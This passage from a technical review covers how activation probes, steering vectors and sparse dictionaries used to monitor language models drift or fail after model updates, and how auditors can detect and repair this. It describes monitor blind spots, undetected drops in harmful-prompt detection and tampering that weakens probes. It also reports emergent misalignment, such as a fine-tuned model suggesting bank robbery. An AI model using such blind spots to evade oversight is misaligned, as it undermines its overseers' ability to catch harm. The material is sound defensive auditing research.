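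The first phase covered six updates from a base model to its chat version, plus the update from the Llama 3 8B base model to Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the seven updates were tested on a second dataset, for a total of nine cells, and the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of them. The second phase had nine updates between chat models or successive stages of post-training. The rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. Some examples from both phases:

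| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught, old → new | AUC, old → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% → 43% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, base to fine-tuned on example answers | 5.9 | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
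| OLMo 2 7B, next stage (preference optimisation) | 1.05 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The worst case was the first Mistral update, which raised the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is 17.4, not about 15, because it is the average of the ratios from the 1,000 random divisions.) Yet AUC fell by only 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 cells. None of these probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

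When the false-positive rate rose sharply, the probe also caught more harmful prompts, as it would with a lower threshold. The extra false positives waste reviewers' time and annoy users. The second Mistral update is more worrying because it had the opposite effect, cutting the share of harmful prompts the probe caught from 74% to 37%. There was no rise in alarms or clear fall in AUC that would alert anyone to this drop.

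Differences in how the models read the prompts may partly explain why thresholds appeared to survive updates between chat models much better than updates from base to chat models. In the first phase, Shire and Kim gave chat models raw text without the usual template. In the second, they used the template and averaged over the user's message. When they instead read the last position of the template, the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 chat at least halved the rate instead of doubling it. They also reselected the layer for this test, so the position may not be the only cause.

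Two anonymous studies that Shire and Kim summarise have similar findings. *The Base Case* (2026), which used OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B with a 5% false-positive target, found that updating an already post-trained model moved the threshold less than updating a base model. *Fighting the Drift* (2026) followed probes through the training stages of OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3-4B and found that most of the gap between old and retrained probes had appeared by the end of the first stage, fine-tuning on example answers. The later stages also made little difference in Shire and Kim's own data, with ratios between 0.78 and 1.06 for OLMo 2 and Tulu 3.

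The content of the fine-tuning data matters as well. Shire and Kim trained LoRA adapters for Mistral 7B on general instructions and on two safety datasets. By their measure, the false-positive rate ended up five to seven times as far from its target with the safety adapters as with the general one. More training didn't increase the error, which was largest after only 25 steps. One of the safety datasets overlapped with the test prompts, but the other showed the same pattern. They trained each adapter only once, so the exact ratios could change in a second run.

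### How a small shift multiplies false alarms

Shire and Kim explain most of the drift with the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores. Let $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ be these values before the update, and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ the values after it. Their two-moment model moves and stretches every old benign score $s$ to

$$\tilde{s} = \mu_1 + (s - \mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0},$$

and then counts how many of the results exceed the old threshold $T$.

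Suppose benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate is then 2.326. If the update raises every score by 0.5, benign prompts that previously scored above 1.826 now trigger the alarm, and the false-positive rate rises to 3.4%. If the standard deviation also grows to 1.2, the threshold is (2.326 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.52 standard deviations above the new mean, and the rate is 6.4%. If the update instead lowered every score by 0.5 without changing the spread, the rate would fall to 0.24%.

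Suppose harmful scores have mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1 before the update. The AUC is 0.96, and the probe catches 57% of harmful prompts. Raising all scores by 0.5 leaves the AUC unchanged but increases the share caught to 75%.

At a looser threshold, the same shift multiplies the false-alarm rate by a smaller factor, although it adds more false alarms in absolute terms. For a 5% target, the threshold is 1.645, and a shift of 0.5 raises the rate to 12.6%. That is 2.5 times the target, compared with 3.4 times for a 1% target. Shire and Kim found a similar pattern: 11 of their 18 cells were damaged at a 1% target and 6 at a 5% target.

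For the second phase, Shire and Kim recorded their predictions before seeing any test scores. Their model came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of 63 cells, which covered several layers per update. Many of those cells were easy to predict because they had barely changed. Among the 22 that had moved substantially, the model came that close in 77%, compared with 41% for a version that allowed a shift but no change in spread. The method uses scores from the updated model, so it explains drift after the fact.

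### Detecting the drift without labels

An auditor can turn the same idea into a check by running stored benign prompts through the updated model and comparing the normal tails above the old threshold:

$$G = \frac{1 - \Phi\big((T - \mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1 - \Phi\big((T - \mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}.$$

In the example with a shift of 0.5 and no change in spread, $G$ is 3.4. Shire and Kim raise a warning if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. They tested this and other checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer from the first phase:

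| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, using Duan's criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated ratio $G$ | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of benign prompts above $T$ | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the scores' distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Direct counting works about as well as the formula and doesn't assume normally distributed scores, so most auditors can simply count. The sample has to be large enough, because with 1,000 benign prompts and a true rate of 1%, chance alone could easily produce between 4 and 16 alarms. With 5,000 prompts, the range is about 36 to 64, which makes a real doubling of the rate much easier to recognise.

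Comparing the two models' activations is less reliable. Centred kernel alignment, a common measure of similarity, is 1 for identical representations. Its value for the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 base models was at least 0.993 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate tripled.

### Comparing the repairs

The simplest repair for a drifting threshold is to keep the probe unchanged, score benign prompts on the updated model, and choose a new threshold that flags 1% of them. Shire and Kim compared this with several other repairs that need no new labels. The figures are for the nine first-phase cells, and a value of 1 means the false-positive rate equals the target.

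| Repair | False-positive rate ÷ target |
|---|---|
| Reset the threshold on stored benign prompts | 0.98–1.02 |
| Reset the threshold on fresh benign prompts | 0.96–1.02 |
| Flag the same share of live traffic as before, 1% harmful both times | 0.98–1.09 |
| The same, but harmful share rises from 1% to 5% | 0.12–0.31 |
| Restandardise activations on half harmful, half benign prompts | 1.01–1.71 |
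| Restandardise activations on live traffic, 1% harmful | 4.7–24.4 |
| Realign with a ridge map, old threshold | Off by more than a factor of 1.5 in 9 of 9 |
| Realign with a rotation, old threshold | Off by more than a factor of 1.5 in 6 of 9 |

Repairs based on live traffic fail when the mix of prompts changes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful, and the old threshold flags 7 of them along with 10 benign ones. Keeping the flagged share the same after the update means flagging the 17 highest-scoring prompts in every 1,000. If 50 of those 1,000 are now harmful, nearly all 17 flagged prompts may be among them. False alarms then almost disappear, but the probe can catch at most 17 of the 50 harmful prompts, or 34%.

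Restandardising has a similar weakness. The probe subtracts the average activation of its training prompts, half of which were harmful. If the auditor recalculates that average on mostly benign traffic, benign prompts move toward the middle of the scale and their scores rise. In most cells, this was worse than leaving the probe unchanged.

AUC was high after realignment in every case Shire and Kim tested, but it was also high for the unrepaired probes, so the ranking didn't need repair. The old threshold was usually still wrong after realignment. Ridge regression, one way to fit the map, penalises large coefficients and so can pull predicted activations toward their average. That would change the spread of the scores and how many exceed the threshold. A pure rotation avoids this shrinkage. In the second phase, it missed the target by more than a factor of 1.5 in 4 of 9 cells, while ridge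 did so in all 9. In Shire and Kim's other comparisons, the result depended on how strongly they had regularised the probe, so the evidence doesn't settle which map is better.

Duan's results are therefore compatible with Shire and Kim's. A realignment map can restore a damaged ranking, and a new threshold can restore the false-positive rate, but neither reliably fixes both. Shire and Kim report that label-free alignment in *Fighting the Drift* closed much of the gap between old and retrained probes, but the aligned probes sometimes performed worse than retrained ones, or even worse than unrepaired ones.

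### What a new threshold can't fix

Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee that the probe catches as many harmful prompts as it used to. After the first Mistral update, the old threshold caught 89% of harmful prompts on one of the two datasets, up from 71% before it. A new threshold returned the false-positive rate to 1% but caught only 63%, revealing a loss of sensitivity that the extra false alarms had hidden. Varshney found the same limit with artificial scores, where a new threshold recovered most of the accuracy lost to a uniform shift but less than half of the accuracy lost when harmful and benign scores moved closer together.

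The benign prompts also have to resemble the prompts the probe is used on. *The Base Case* reports that resetting the threshold on benign prompts from a different population left the rate off target. Tsatsos found that, even without a model update, a threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts in another collection, OR-Bench.

Auditors need to count false positives separately for benign prompts that sound harmful. At the default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of such prompts in OR-Bench on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. In Shire and Kim's update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the probe flagged safe XSTest prompts more than twice as often after the update, but its false-positive rate on the main dataset rose by just 17%, so an auditor who used only the main dataset would have left the threshold unchanged.

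A working probe doesn't show that the model is still safe, either. Another anonymous study that Shire and Kim cite, *Frozen Input-Harm Probes Under Compression* (2026), found that a probe could keep its AUC on a compressed model, but that this didn't guarantee the model still refused harmful requests. The probe measures whether the prompt is harmful, so the auditor has to test the model's response separately.

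### An order for the checks and repairs

The evidence supports checking the threshold first, because this needs no labels and reveals failures that AUC misses. The check is worth doing even after quantisation, because Duan found little loss of AUC there but didn't measure the false-positive rate at the old threshold.

1. Run the stored benign prompts through the updated model, using the template and token positions the probe will have in use. Count how many exceed the old threshold, with a separate count for benign prompts that sound harmful.
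2. Run the stored harmful prompts as well. Compare the AUC and the share caught at the old threshold with the original results.
3. If the AUC has held up but the false-positive rate has moved, reset the threshold on trusted benign prompts. Measure the share of harmful prompts caught at the new threshold, and retrain the probe if it is too low.
4. If the AUC has fallen, retrain the probe on the updated model when the old labels still apply. When new labels would be expensive, try a realignment map first.
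5. After retraining or realigning, set a new threshold on benign prompts that played no part in the fitting, then repeat the first two checks on prompts held out from both steps.

Duan recommends trying realignment before retraining, but retraining takes little work when the old labels still apply. Realignment makes more sense when a probe detects something the model did, or when one realignment map could repair many probes that read the same layer.

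The stored prompts need protection because someone who can tamper with them or with the update may be able to weaken the probe without triggering these checks. Once the probe passes, its threshold and the new benign scores become the baseline for the next release.

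## Moving tools to a separately trained model

A probe trained on one model can fail on a separately trained model even when it has the right number of weights. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes a test with the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, which both have 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. The researchers trained probes on one model's activations for trivia questions and applied them unchanged to the other. The average AUC was 0.48, about the same as guessing, compared with 0.97 on the original model. When they described each prompt by its similarity to 300 anchor prompts, the average AUC between the two models rose to 0.94.

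The second model therefore held much the same information in different coordinates, and an auditor who can convert between them may be able to keep using the tool. Realignment maps make this conversion after fine-tuning. A map to a separately trained successor may also have to handle changes in width, depth and tokenizer.

### Fitting the map

As after fine-tuning, the auditor needs paired activations from the same unlabelled texts, $x$ from the old model and $x'$ from the new one. An affine map, which is a matrix plus a constant vector, then predicts one from the other. Ridge regression picks the matrix $B$ and vector $b_0$ that minimise

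$$\sum_i \lVert x'_i - Bx_i - b_0\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert B\rVert^2.$$

The second term is the penalty on large coefficients. Swapping the two models gives a reverse map, $x \approx Ax' + a_0$.

If the models share a tokenizer, the auditor can pair their activations at every token. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo et al., 2025) did this with pairs of models from the same family. Models with different tokenizers split a text at different places, so *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi et al., 2026) paired activations only at the last token of each prompt.

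Layers also need to be paired, most simply by relative depth, so that layer 16 of 32 goes with layer 40 of 80. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained maps that predict each layer's activations in one model from several layers of the other. Across 42 pairs of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, these maps predicted activations better than maps that paired single layers.

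All of this requires running the old model. If its developer plans to withdraw it, the auditor can save its activations first. For 5,400 prompts, the last-token activations at every layer of a 32-layer model with a width of 4,096 take up about 2.8 gigabytes. But the auditor can't add prompts to that set after the model is withdrawn, and the choice of prompts matters a great deal.

### Carrying a tool through the map

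A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so the constant cancels and the carried vector is $Bv$. A probe goes the other way and, as with a realignment map, scores new activations converted back to the old coordinates:

$$w\cdot(Ax' + a_0) = (A^\top w)\cdot x' + w\cdot a_0.$$

The carried probe therefore has weights $A^\top w$. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) stress in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the two rules can give different vectors. Suppose the new model stores the second coordinate of the toy activation at twice the size, so (2, 4) becomes (2, 8). The steering vector (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 1.6), but the probe (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.6, 0.4), which still scores the prompt at 4.4. An auditor who used the steering rule for the probe would get a score of 14. The rules agree only when the map is a rotation, with or without a uniform change of scale.

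A dictionary needs both maps. The auditor converts the new activation to the old coordinates, applies the old dictionary, and converts the reconstruction back. Chen and colleagues show that these three steps collapse into a single new dictionary:

$$W'_{enc} = W_{enc}A, \quad b'_{enc} = W_{enc}a_0 + b_{enc}, \quad W'_{dec} = BW_{dec}, \quad b'_{dec} = Bb_{dec} + b_0.$$

Each feature keeps its number, as in a warm start. However, a dictionary from a narrower model can't use all of a wider model's residual stream. The stream has 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in Gemma 2 9B, so a dictionary carried from the first to the second can't read from or write to at least 1,280 of the 9B model's dimensions.

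### Dictionaries need further training

Chen and colleagues transferred dictionaries from a smaller model to a larger one within each of three model families. They fitted two maps between the models on web text, one in each direction, and added a penalty that pushed each map to invert the other.

| | Pythia-70M to 160M | GPT-2 small to medium | Gemma 2 2B to 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance unexplained, old model | 17% | 11% | 21% |
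| Variance unexplained, new model | 52% | 39% | 42% |
| Rise in loss when spliced, old model | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Rise in loss when spliced, new model | 2.16 | 0.96 | 0.85 |

None of these carried dictionaries would be good enough for an audit, but they are better than random ones, so the researchers used them as starting points for further training. On Pythia-160M, a dictionary that started from the carried weights explained about 90% of the variance with 30–50% less compute than one that started from random weights. Fitting the map took about 1% as much compute as a full training run.

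These figures assume that the activations are already stored, so they leave out the compute needed to run the two models to fit the map. For very small dictionaries, fitting the map took more compute than it saved. The researchers also found more dead features after a mapped start, because the new dictionary inherited those of the old one. They had switched off the usual remedy to make compute easier to count. Even the best saving is much smaller than that from the warm start on Mistral's chat model, which took about a tenth as many steps as the original training.

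The old labels also carry over unevenly. Chen and colleagues studied which features carry over by asking a language model to rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content. They classed features that activated on every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, as structural and the rest as semantic. Structural features carried over fairly consistently between the two GPT-2 models, while semantic ones tended to carry over either very well or very badly. Most of the features an auditor cares about are probably semantic, so their labels need testing one by one.

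Another approach is to build a dictionary for several models from the start. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes one for four models with about a billion parameters each. To add a model, the builder trains a new encoder, decoder and biases for it and keeps the shared features and their descriptions unchanged. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) similarly uses a shared dictionary of 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. On the same input, two models had roughly 24 active features in common, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.6. The overlap was just as high for an OLMo model that was added after the dictionary was finished. An auditor with an ordinary dictionary for one old model would have to build a new dictionary to use either method.

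### How much carries over depends on the prompts

Directions and probes carry over much better than dictionaries. Armstrong and colleagues tested this with 11 chat models from five families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, which gives 110 ordered pairs. They carried three tools:

- a refusal direction, built from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions;
- a correctness direction, built from 50 multiple-choice questions, which picks the answer whose activation lies furthest along it;
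- a sentiment probe, built from 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

They measured recovery, the share of the target model's own effect that the carried tool reproduces:

$$R = \frac{E_{carried} - E_0}{E_{own} - E_0}.$$

For refusal, $E$ is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses when the researchers add the direction to its activations, and $E_0$ is the share it refuses without the addition. If the model's own direction raises refusals from 2% to 52% and the carried direction raises them to 29%, recovery is 54%. For correctness, $E_0$ is the model's accuracy when it chooses the answer to which it assigns the highest probability.

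The researchers then changed only the prompts used to fit the map. The general map used 5,400 questions from nine areas, including mathematics, law and medicine. A second map added unlabeled prompts of the kind the tool reads, such as 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions. A third took similar prompts from other datasets, and a fourth used only GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

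| Map fitted on | Refusal, recovery | ARC science questions, recovery | TruthfulQA, recovery | Sentiment, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General prompts | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General and task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| General and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| GSM8K only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| No map, random direction | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

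The target models' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%, so the transferred probes matched them once the map's training data included some reviews. Transferring refusal directions took very few extra prompts. With 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts, average recovery was 102%, and 97% of 500 runs reached at least 80%, although the worst reached only 44%. Model size made little difference to how well refusal directions transferred. A direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama recovered 101% of the effect in the 70-billion-parameter one.

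The figure for ARC is low even though the general prompts included 600 ARC questions. The general prompts contained only questions, while the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by a possible answer. Prompts on the right topic aren't enough if their format differs from that of the text the tool is applied to.

### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues explain these results with a calculation. Ridge regression can learn how the models correspond only along directions in which the old model's activations vary across the chosen prompts. Along any other direction, the penalty shrinks the map toward zero, so the part of the tool that lies along that direction is lost.

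Let $s_i$ measure how much the old activations vary along their $i$-th principal direction (the sum of squared deviations over all prompts), and let $t_i$ be the tool's component along that direction. The coverage score is

$$c = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i t_i^2\left(\frac{s_i}{s_i+\lambda}\right)^2}{\sum_i t_i^2}}.$$

In a toy example, both models use the same coordinates, the direction is (0.6, 0.8), and $\lambda$ = 1. If the prompts vary only along the first axis, with $s_1$ = 99 and $s_2$ = 0, the map shrinks the first component by 1% and deletes the second. The carried direction is then (0.594, 0), which is 53 degrees from the original, and the score is 0.59. Adding a few prompts that raise $s_2$ to 9 changes the carried direction to (0.594, 0.72), which is less than 3 degrees from the original, and raises the score to 0.93.

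If the two models correspond linearly on these prompts, the angle $\theta$ between the expected carried tool and the target's own satisfies

$$\sin\theta \le \kappa\sqrt{1-c^2}.$$

The factor $\kappa$ is at least 1 and depends on the pair of models. It is large when the true correspondence shrinks the tool much more than it shrinks other directions. The bound can be loose. For example, in the second toy case, $\kappa$ is 1 and the bound allows an angle of 21 degrees.

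Refusal runs that scored at least 0.95 recovered 99% on average, and those that scored below 0.8 recovered 4%. The general map scored 0.88 for refusal, and the GSM8K map scored 0.46. Across all maps and pairs, the rank correlation between score and recovery was 0.67 for refusal, about 0.7 for the two correctness tests and 0.45 for sentiment.

An auditor can calculate the score without any labels from the new model, and a low score is a good reason to add prompts before trusting the transferred tool. But no single cutoff works for every tool. The general map scored 0.64 on TruthfulQA and 0.58 on ARC, yet recovery was 77% on TruthfulQA and 16% on ARC. An auditor also can't use the score to tell which pairs of models correspond well, since with the general map it had almost no correlation with refusal recovery across pairs.

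Narrow coverage helps explain some earlier failures. In *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026), Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee found that maps fitted on one domain of reasoning failed on another in all 20 pairs of models they tested. The newer study reproduced this with nine domains. A map fitted on one domain explained 48% of the variance in that domain, but on the other eight it did much worse than guessing the average. A map fitted on all nine explained 47%.

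It may also explain an odd result from Chen and colleagues, who transferred vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in another language. In the 9B model, the transferred German vector worked on 83% of prompts, almost as often as the model's own German vector (85%). The transferred Czech vector never worked, although the model's own worked on 55% of prompts. Transferred vectors generally worked better for languages that were more common in web text, the kind of text used to fit the map.

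### Weaker and negative results

Sadeghi and Becker fitted maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B on Wikipedia text only, then used the maps to move probes and steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment between the models. The moved probes kept 81–91% of the AUC above chance. If a model's own probe has an AUC of 0.97, keeping 85% means an AUC of 0.90. The steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect, less than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. The maps fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts much worse than Wikipedia, as the coverage account would predict. Adding such texts to the fitting data might have narrowed the gap, but the researchers didn't test this.

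Sudakov and colleagues fitted their maps on about 1,000 general conversations, then used them to transfer probes that detect wrong answers to trivia questions. Even their best method reached an AUC of only 0.66 to 0.69, which is too low for most monitoring.

The strongest evidence against carrying directions to a separately trained model comes from *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026). Syed fine-tuned four chat models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code, and they then often put code into answers to unrelated questions. For each model, Syed computed a direction for the new behaviour by taking the difference between its average activations before and after fine-tuning. Subtracting a model's own direction removed the code from between 21 and 51 of its 115 responses. In three of the four models, subtracting random vectors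 of the same length had almost no effect.

Syed then carried each direction to the other three models with a ridge map fitted on the same 115 prompts. In 6 of the 12 cases, the mapped direction removed code from between 13 and 46 responses. But in all six, a random vector of the same length did at least half as well, so these removals are not evidence that the map found the right direction.

Vector length probably explains part of this. Random vectors as long as the model's own direction barely affected Qwen and Llama, but random vectors as long as a carried one affected them strongly. The carried vectors may simply have been long enough to disrupt the model. Armstrong and colleagues set the length from the typical size of the target model's activations, and their random controls recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect. Their test is also harder to pass by accident, because a disrupted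 model may stop writing code but is unlikely to start refusing politely.

Syed also fitted the maps on only 115 prompts. In the study by Armstrong and colleagues, maps fitted on 600 prompts from nine domains explained 27% of the variance at middle depth, compared with 47% for 5,400 prompts. There may be a more basic problem, because Syed's direction separates two versions of a model, whereas a refusal direction separates two kinds of prompt. Syed fitted the map on "aligned activations", which could mean paired activations or activations from before the harmful fine-tuning. If the map was fitted on only one version of each model, even thousands of prompts might not have covered the change between versions. This matters because auditors often want to detect what an update changed.

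Syed recommends that auditors build probes within each model, and suggests nonlinear methods such as crosscoders for transferring corrections between architectures. But a more flexible map may not help. On the general prompts, Armstrong and colleagues' nonlinear map recovered 54% of refusal, the same as their linear one. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports that flexible maps fitted the paired activations better than pure rotations did but transferred probes less well. Auditors therefore can't choose a map by how well it predicts activations.

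Earlier work on steering has had mixed results. Oozeer and colleagues (2025) transferred vectors that remove backdoors or change refusal between models of up to 3 billion parameters, mostly with a nonlinear autoencoder. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) describes Oozeer and colleagues' results with affine maps as mixed or negative, even though the maps were fitted on the same data as the vectors. Those maps should have had good coverage, so poor coverage can't fully explain the weak results.

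Bello and colleagues fitted affine maps on ten million tokens of general text and found that a refusal vector transferred between Gemma 2 2B and 9B worked about as well as the target model's own, but each point on their refusal curves averages only 15 responses. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) cites a larger study by Agarwal (2026) of 20 pairs, in which transferred vectors succeeded 71% of the time and the models' own vectors 68%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and a baseline reached 66%, so that test is a poor way to distinguish good vectors from bad ones.

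### When mapping saves work

The fair comparison is with building the tool on the new model from the same texts. Armstrong and colleagues made it for each tool:

| Tool and texts | Carried from the old model | Built on the new model with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 16 prompts of each kind | 103% | 97% |
| ARC, 10 questions | 44% | 70% |
| ARC, 200 questions | 88% | 109% |
| TruthfulQA, 10 questions | 91% | 96% |
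| TruthfulQA, 200 questions | 98% | 101% |

Mapping a refusal direction to the new model saves almost nothing, because the auditor has to collect harmful and harmless prompts to fit the map, and averaging the new model's activations over those same prompts already gives a working direction. Mapping helps more with the other tools, because their labels are harder to replace. Without labels, the researchers' best result on ARC was worse than using no direction, and a sentiment probe was 22 points less accurate than one built with labels. The mapped ARC direction worked about as well as one built from 25 labelled questions on the new model. A sentiment probe mapped using only 10 reviews was 9 points more accurate than one built from the same reviews with labels.

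Even these savings apply only if the auditor no longer has the original labels. Whether an answer is correct or a review is positive doesn't depend on the model, so an auditor who kept the 50 labelled questions can run them through the successor and rebuild the direction in minutes. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* lists cases where this isn't possible: the owner has deleted the data, privacy or compliance rules prevent moving it, or it belongs to an outside vendor.

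Mapping is more attractive when the labels describe the model's own behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker had three models answer 4,000 factual questions six times each, and trained a probe to recognise questions for which none of the six answers was correct. This required checking 24,000 answers per model. Probes mapped to another model kept 89–96% of their above-chance AUC, though the models agreed only moderately on which questions they couldn't answer. The matching steering vectors, which make a model more likely to answer "I don't know", kept only 30–79% of their effect on uncertain errors.

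An auditor would still need some labelled answers from the new model to confirm that a probe carried over from the old one works. These studies measured AUC or accuracy, not false positives at a strict alarm threshold. The old threshold often fails even after a routine update, so the auditor should use benign prompts to set a new one for the carried-over probe.

### Cases nobody has tested

The evidence is strongest for single directions in open models. Armstrong and colleagues didn't test dictionary features or circuits, and they ran their two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, at 4-bit precision. The largest model Chen and colleagues transferred a dictionary to was Gemma 2 9B, and they measured the training savings only on Pythia-160M and GPT-2 medium. A saving of up to half on models that small is weak evidence about the cost of a full suite of tools for a frontier model.

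Chen and colleagues carried dictionaries only between models of different sizes that shared a tokenizer and training data, and a real successor may change both. Bello and colleagues consider the tokenizer a major obstacle to moving between model families. It is a bigger problem for dictionaries than for most probes, because a dictionary has to work on every token, not just the last. Chen and colleagues' maps also skipped special tokens, including those of the chat template. They suspect this is why the vectors they carried over for following formatting instructions worked poorly in chat models.

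## Finding new behaviours that old tools miss

An old tool can stay accurate on an updated model and still miss behaviours the update added. If fine-tuning makes a model start flattering its users, a probe for cyberattack requests will work as well as before but won't detect the flattery. To find new behaviour, an auditor has to look for differences between the old and updated models, either with the old tools or with new ones built for comparing models.

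### The blind spot

A probe's score is unaffected by changes in a model's activations at right angles to the probe's weight vector. This helps the probe keep working after model updates, but it also means the score cannot be used to detect those changes.

A dictionary covers much more, but it can only represent an activation with the features it has. If the updated model starts using a new direction, the encoder assigns any part of it that resembles an old feature to that feature, and the rest becomes reconstruction error.

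Suppose the toy residual stream has a third dimension that the old model never used. The dictionary's directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), again with thresholds of 4.2. For one prompt, the old model's activation is (0, 2, 0), which is too small to activate any feature. After an update, the model adds a new concept, 5 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0, 3, 4), so the activation becomes (0, 5, 4). The encoder computes 0, 5 and 4 for the three features. Only the second value exceeds the threshold, so the reconstruction is (0, 5, 0). The auditor sees the second feature with its old label and a squared error of 16.

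Even a large error may barely change an average if it is rare. Suppose a new direction is active on 0.1% of tokens and accounts for 10% of the variance on those tokens, and the dictionary captures none of it. If those tokens vary about as much as the rest, the average unexplained variance rises by 0.001 × 0.10 = 0.0001, for example from 0.2500 to 0.2501.

Ordinary training changes the average far more than that. When Du and colleagues used one fixed dictionary to track a model through reinforcement learning, the unexplained variance rose from 0.521 to 0.539, an increase 180 times as large as the one in the example. Even this increase looks small compared with the change in the active features, whose overlap with the original model's fell from 1 to 0.716.

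An auditor can do better by ranking individual tokens by how much their error rose. In the example, a test on 500,000 tokens would contain about 500 affected tokens, on which the unexplained share rises by about 0.1. But if the behaviour needs a rare trigger, the test text has to contain that trigger, because comparing activations can't reveal a behaviour that no input sets off.

### What the reconstruction error contains

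*The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* gives direct evidence that dictionaries leave out traces of fine-tuning. The researchers split each activation into the dictionary's reconstruction and the leftover error, then trained a detector on each part to tell whether a given document had been in the model's fine-tuning data. In Pythia models, detection was weaker from the reconstruction, and the error contained much of the lost signal. The error also gave better detection than the reconstruction in ten combinations of model and dictionary, spanning six architectures. Differences in text length, word choice or activation size didn't explain the result.

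An auditor who looks only at features can miss evidence of what a model was trained on, such as a memorised document. But memorising a document is a very specific change, and a new behaviour that affects many answers might show up more clearly in the features.

Dictionaries can also capture a behaviour partially. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared Gemma Scope dictionaries trained on a base model with versions trained further on chats. The base dictionaries reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, and the further-trained ones reached 0.98. At 0.86, about a quarter of the reconstructed vector's squared length is perpendicular to the true direction, compared with 4% at 0.98. An old dictionary would probably still reveal this behaviour, though less precisely.

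Prasanth K (2026) claims in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* that LoRA fine-tuning creates structure that dictionaries trained on the base model largely fail to capture. Prasanth K fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B with four sizes of adapter and subtracted the original activations from the new ones at six layers. In all 24 combinations of adapter size and layer, Gemma Scope dictionaries reconstructed these differences worse than an output of all zeros would have. Dictionaries trained on the differences did much better.

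However, Gemma Scope's biases and thresholds suit whole activations, so its failure on differences doesn't show that it would miss the same change inside a whole activation. The study reports that the new dictionaries' features had an average cosine similarity of only 0.07 with their closest Gemma Scope features. It treats zero as the chance level, but the best match among 16,384 random directions in a space of this size would also average about 0.07. The new features may be unlike the old ones, or they may be mostly noise learned from just 2,000 prompts.

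### New behaviour from old features

Galichin and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly reuses existing features. If so, an old dictionary could reveal a new behaviour through a change in how often those features activate. The best example comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave harmfully on unrelated topics.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of examples of bad advice or insecure code. One model trained on incorrect car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

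Their dictionary came from the GPT-4o base model. It had 2.1 million features, trained on 136 billion tokens of activations from the middle layer. They applied it unchanged to the chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning, so by then it was two updates old. They narrowed down the features in five steps:

1. Run 44 test prompts through both chat models and calculate how much each feature's average activation rose.
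2. Keep the 1,000 features that rose most.
3. Steer the original chat model with each of these at a fixed strength, and keep the 40 that cause the most misaligned answers.
4. Adjust the strength for each feature so that no more than 10% of answers are incoherent, and keep the 10 with the strongest effect.
5. Interpret these 10 by reading the texts that activate them most.

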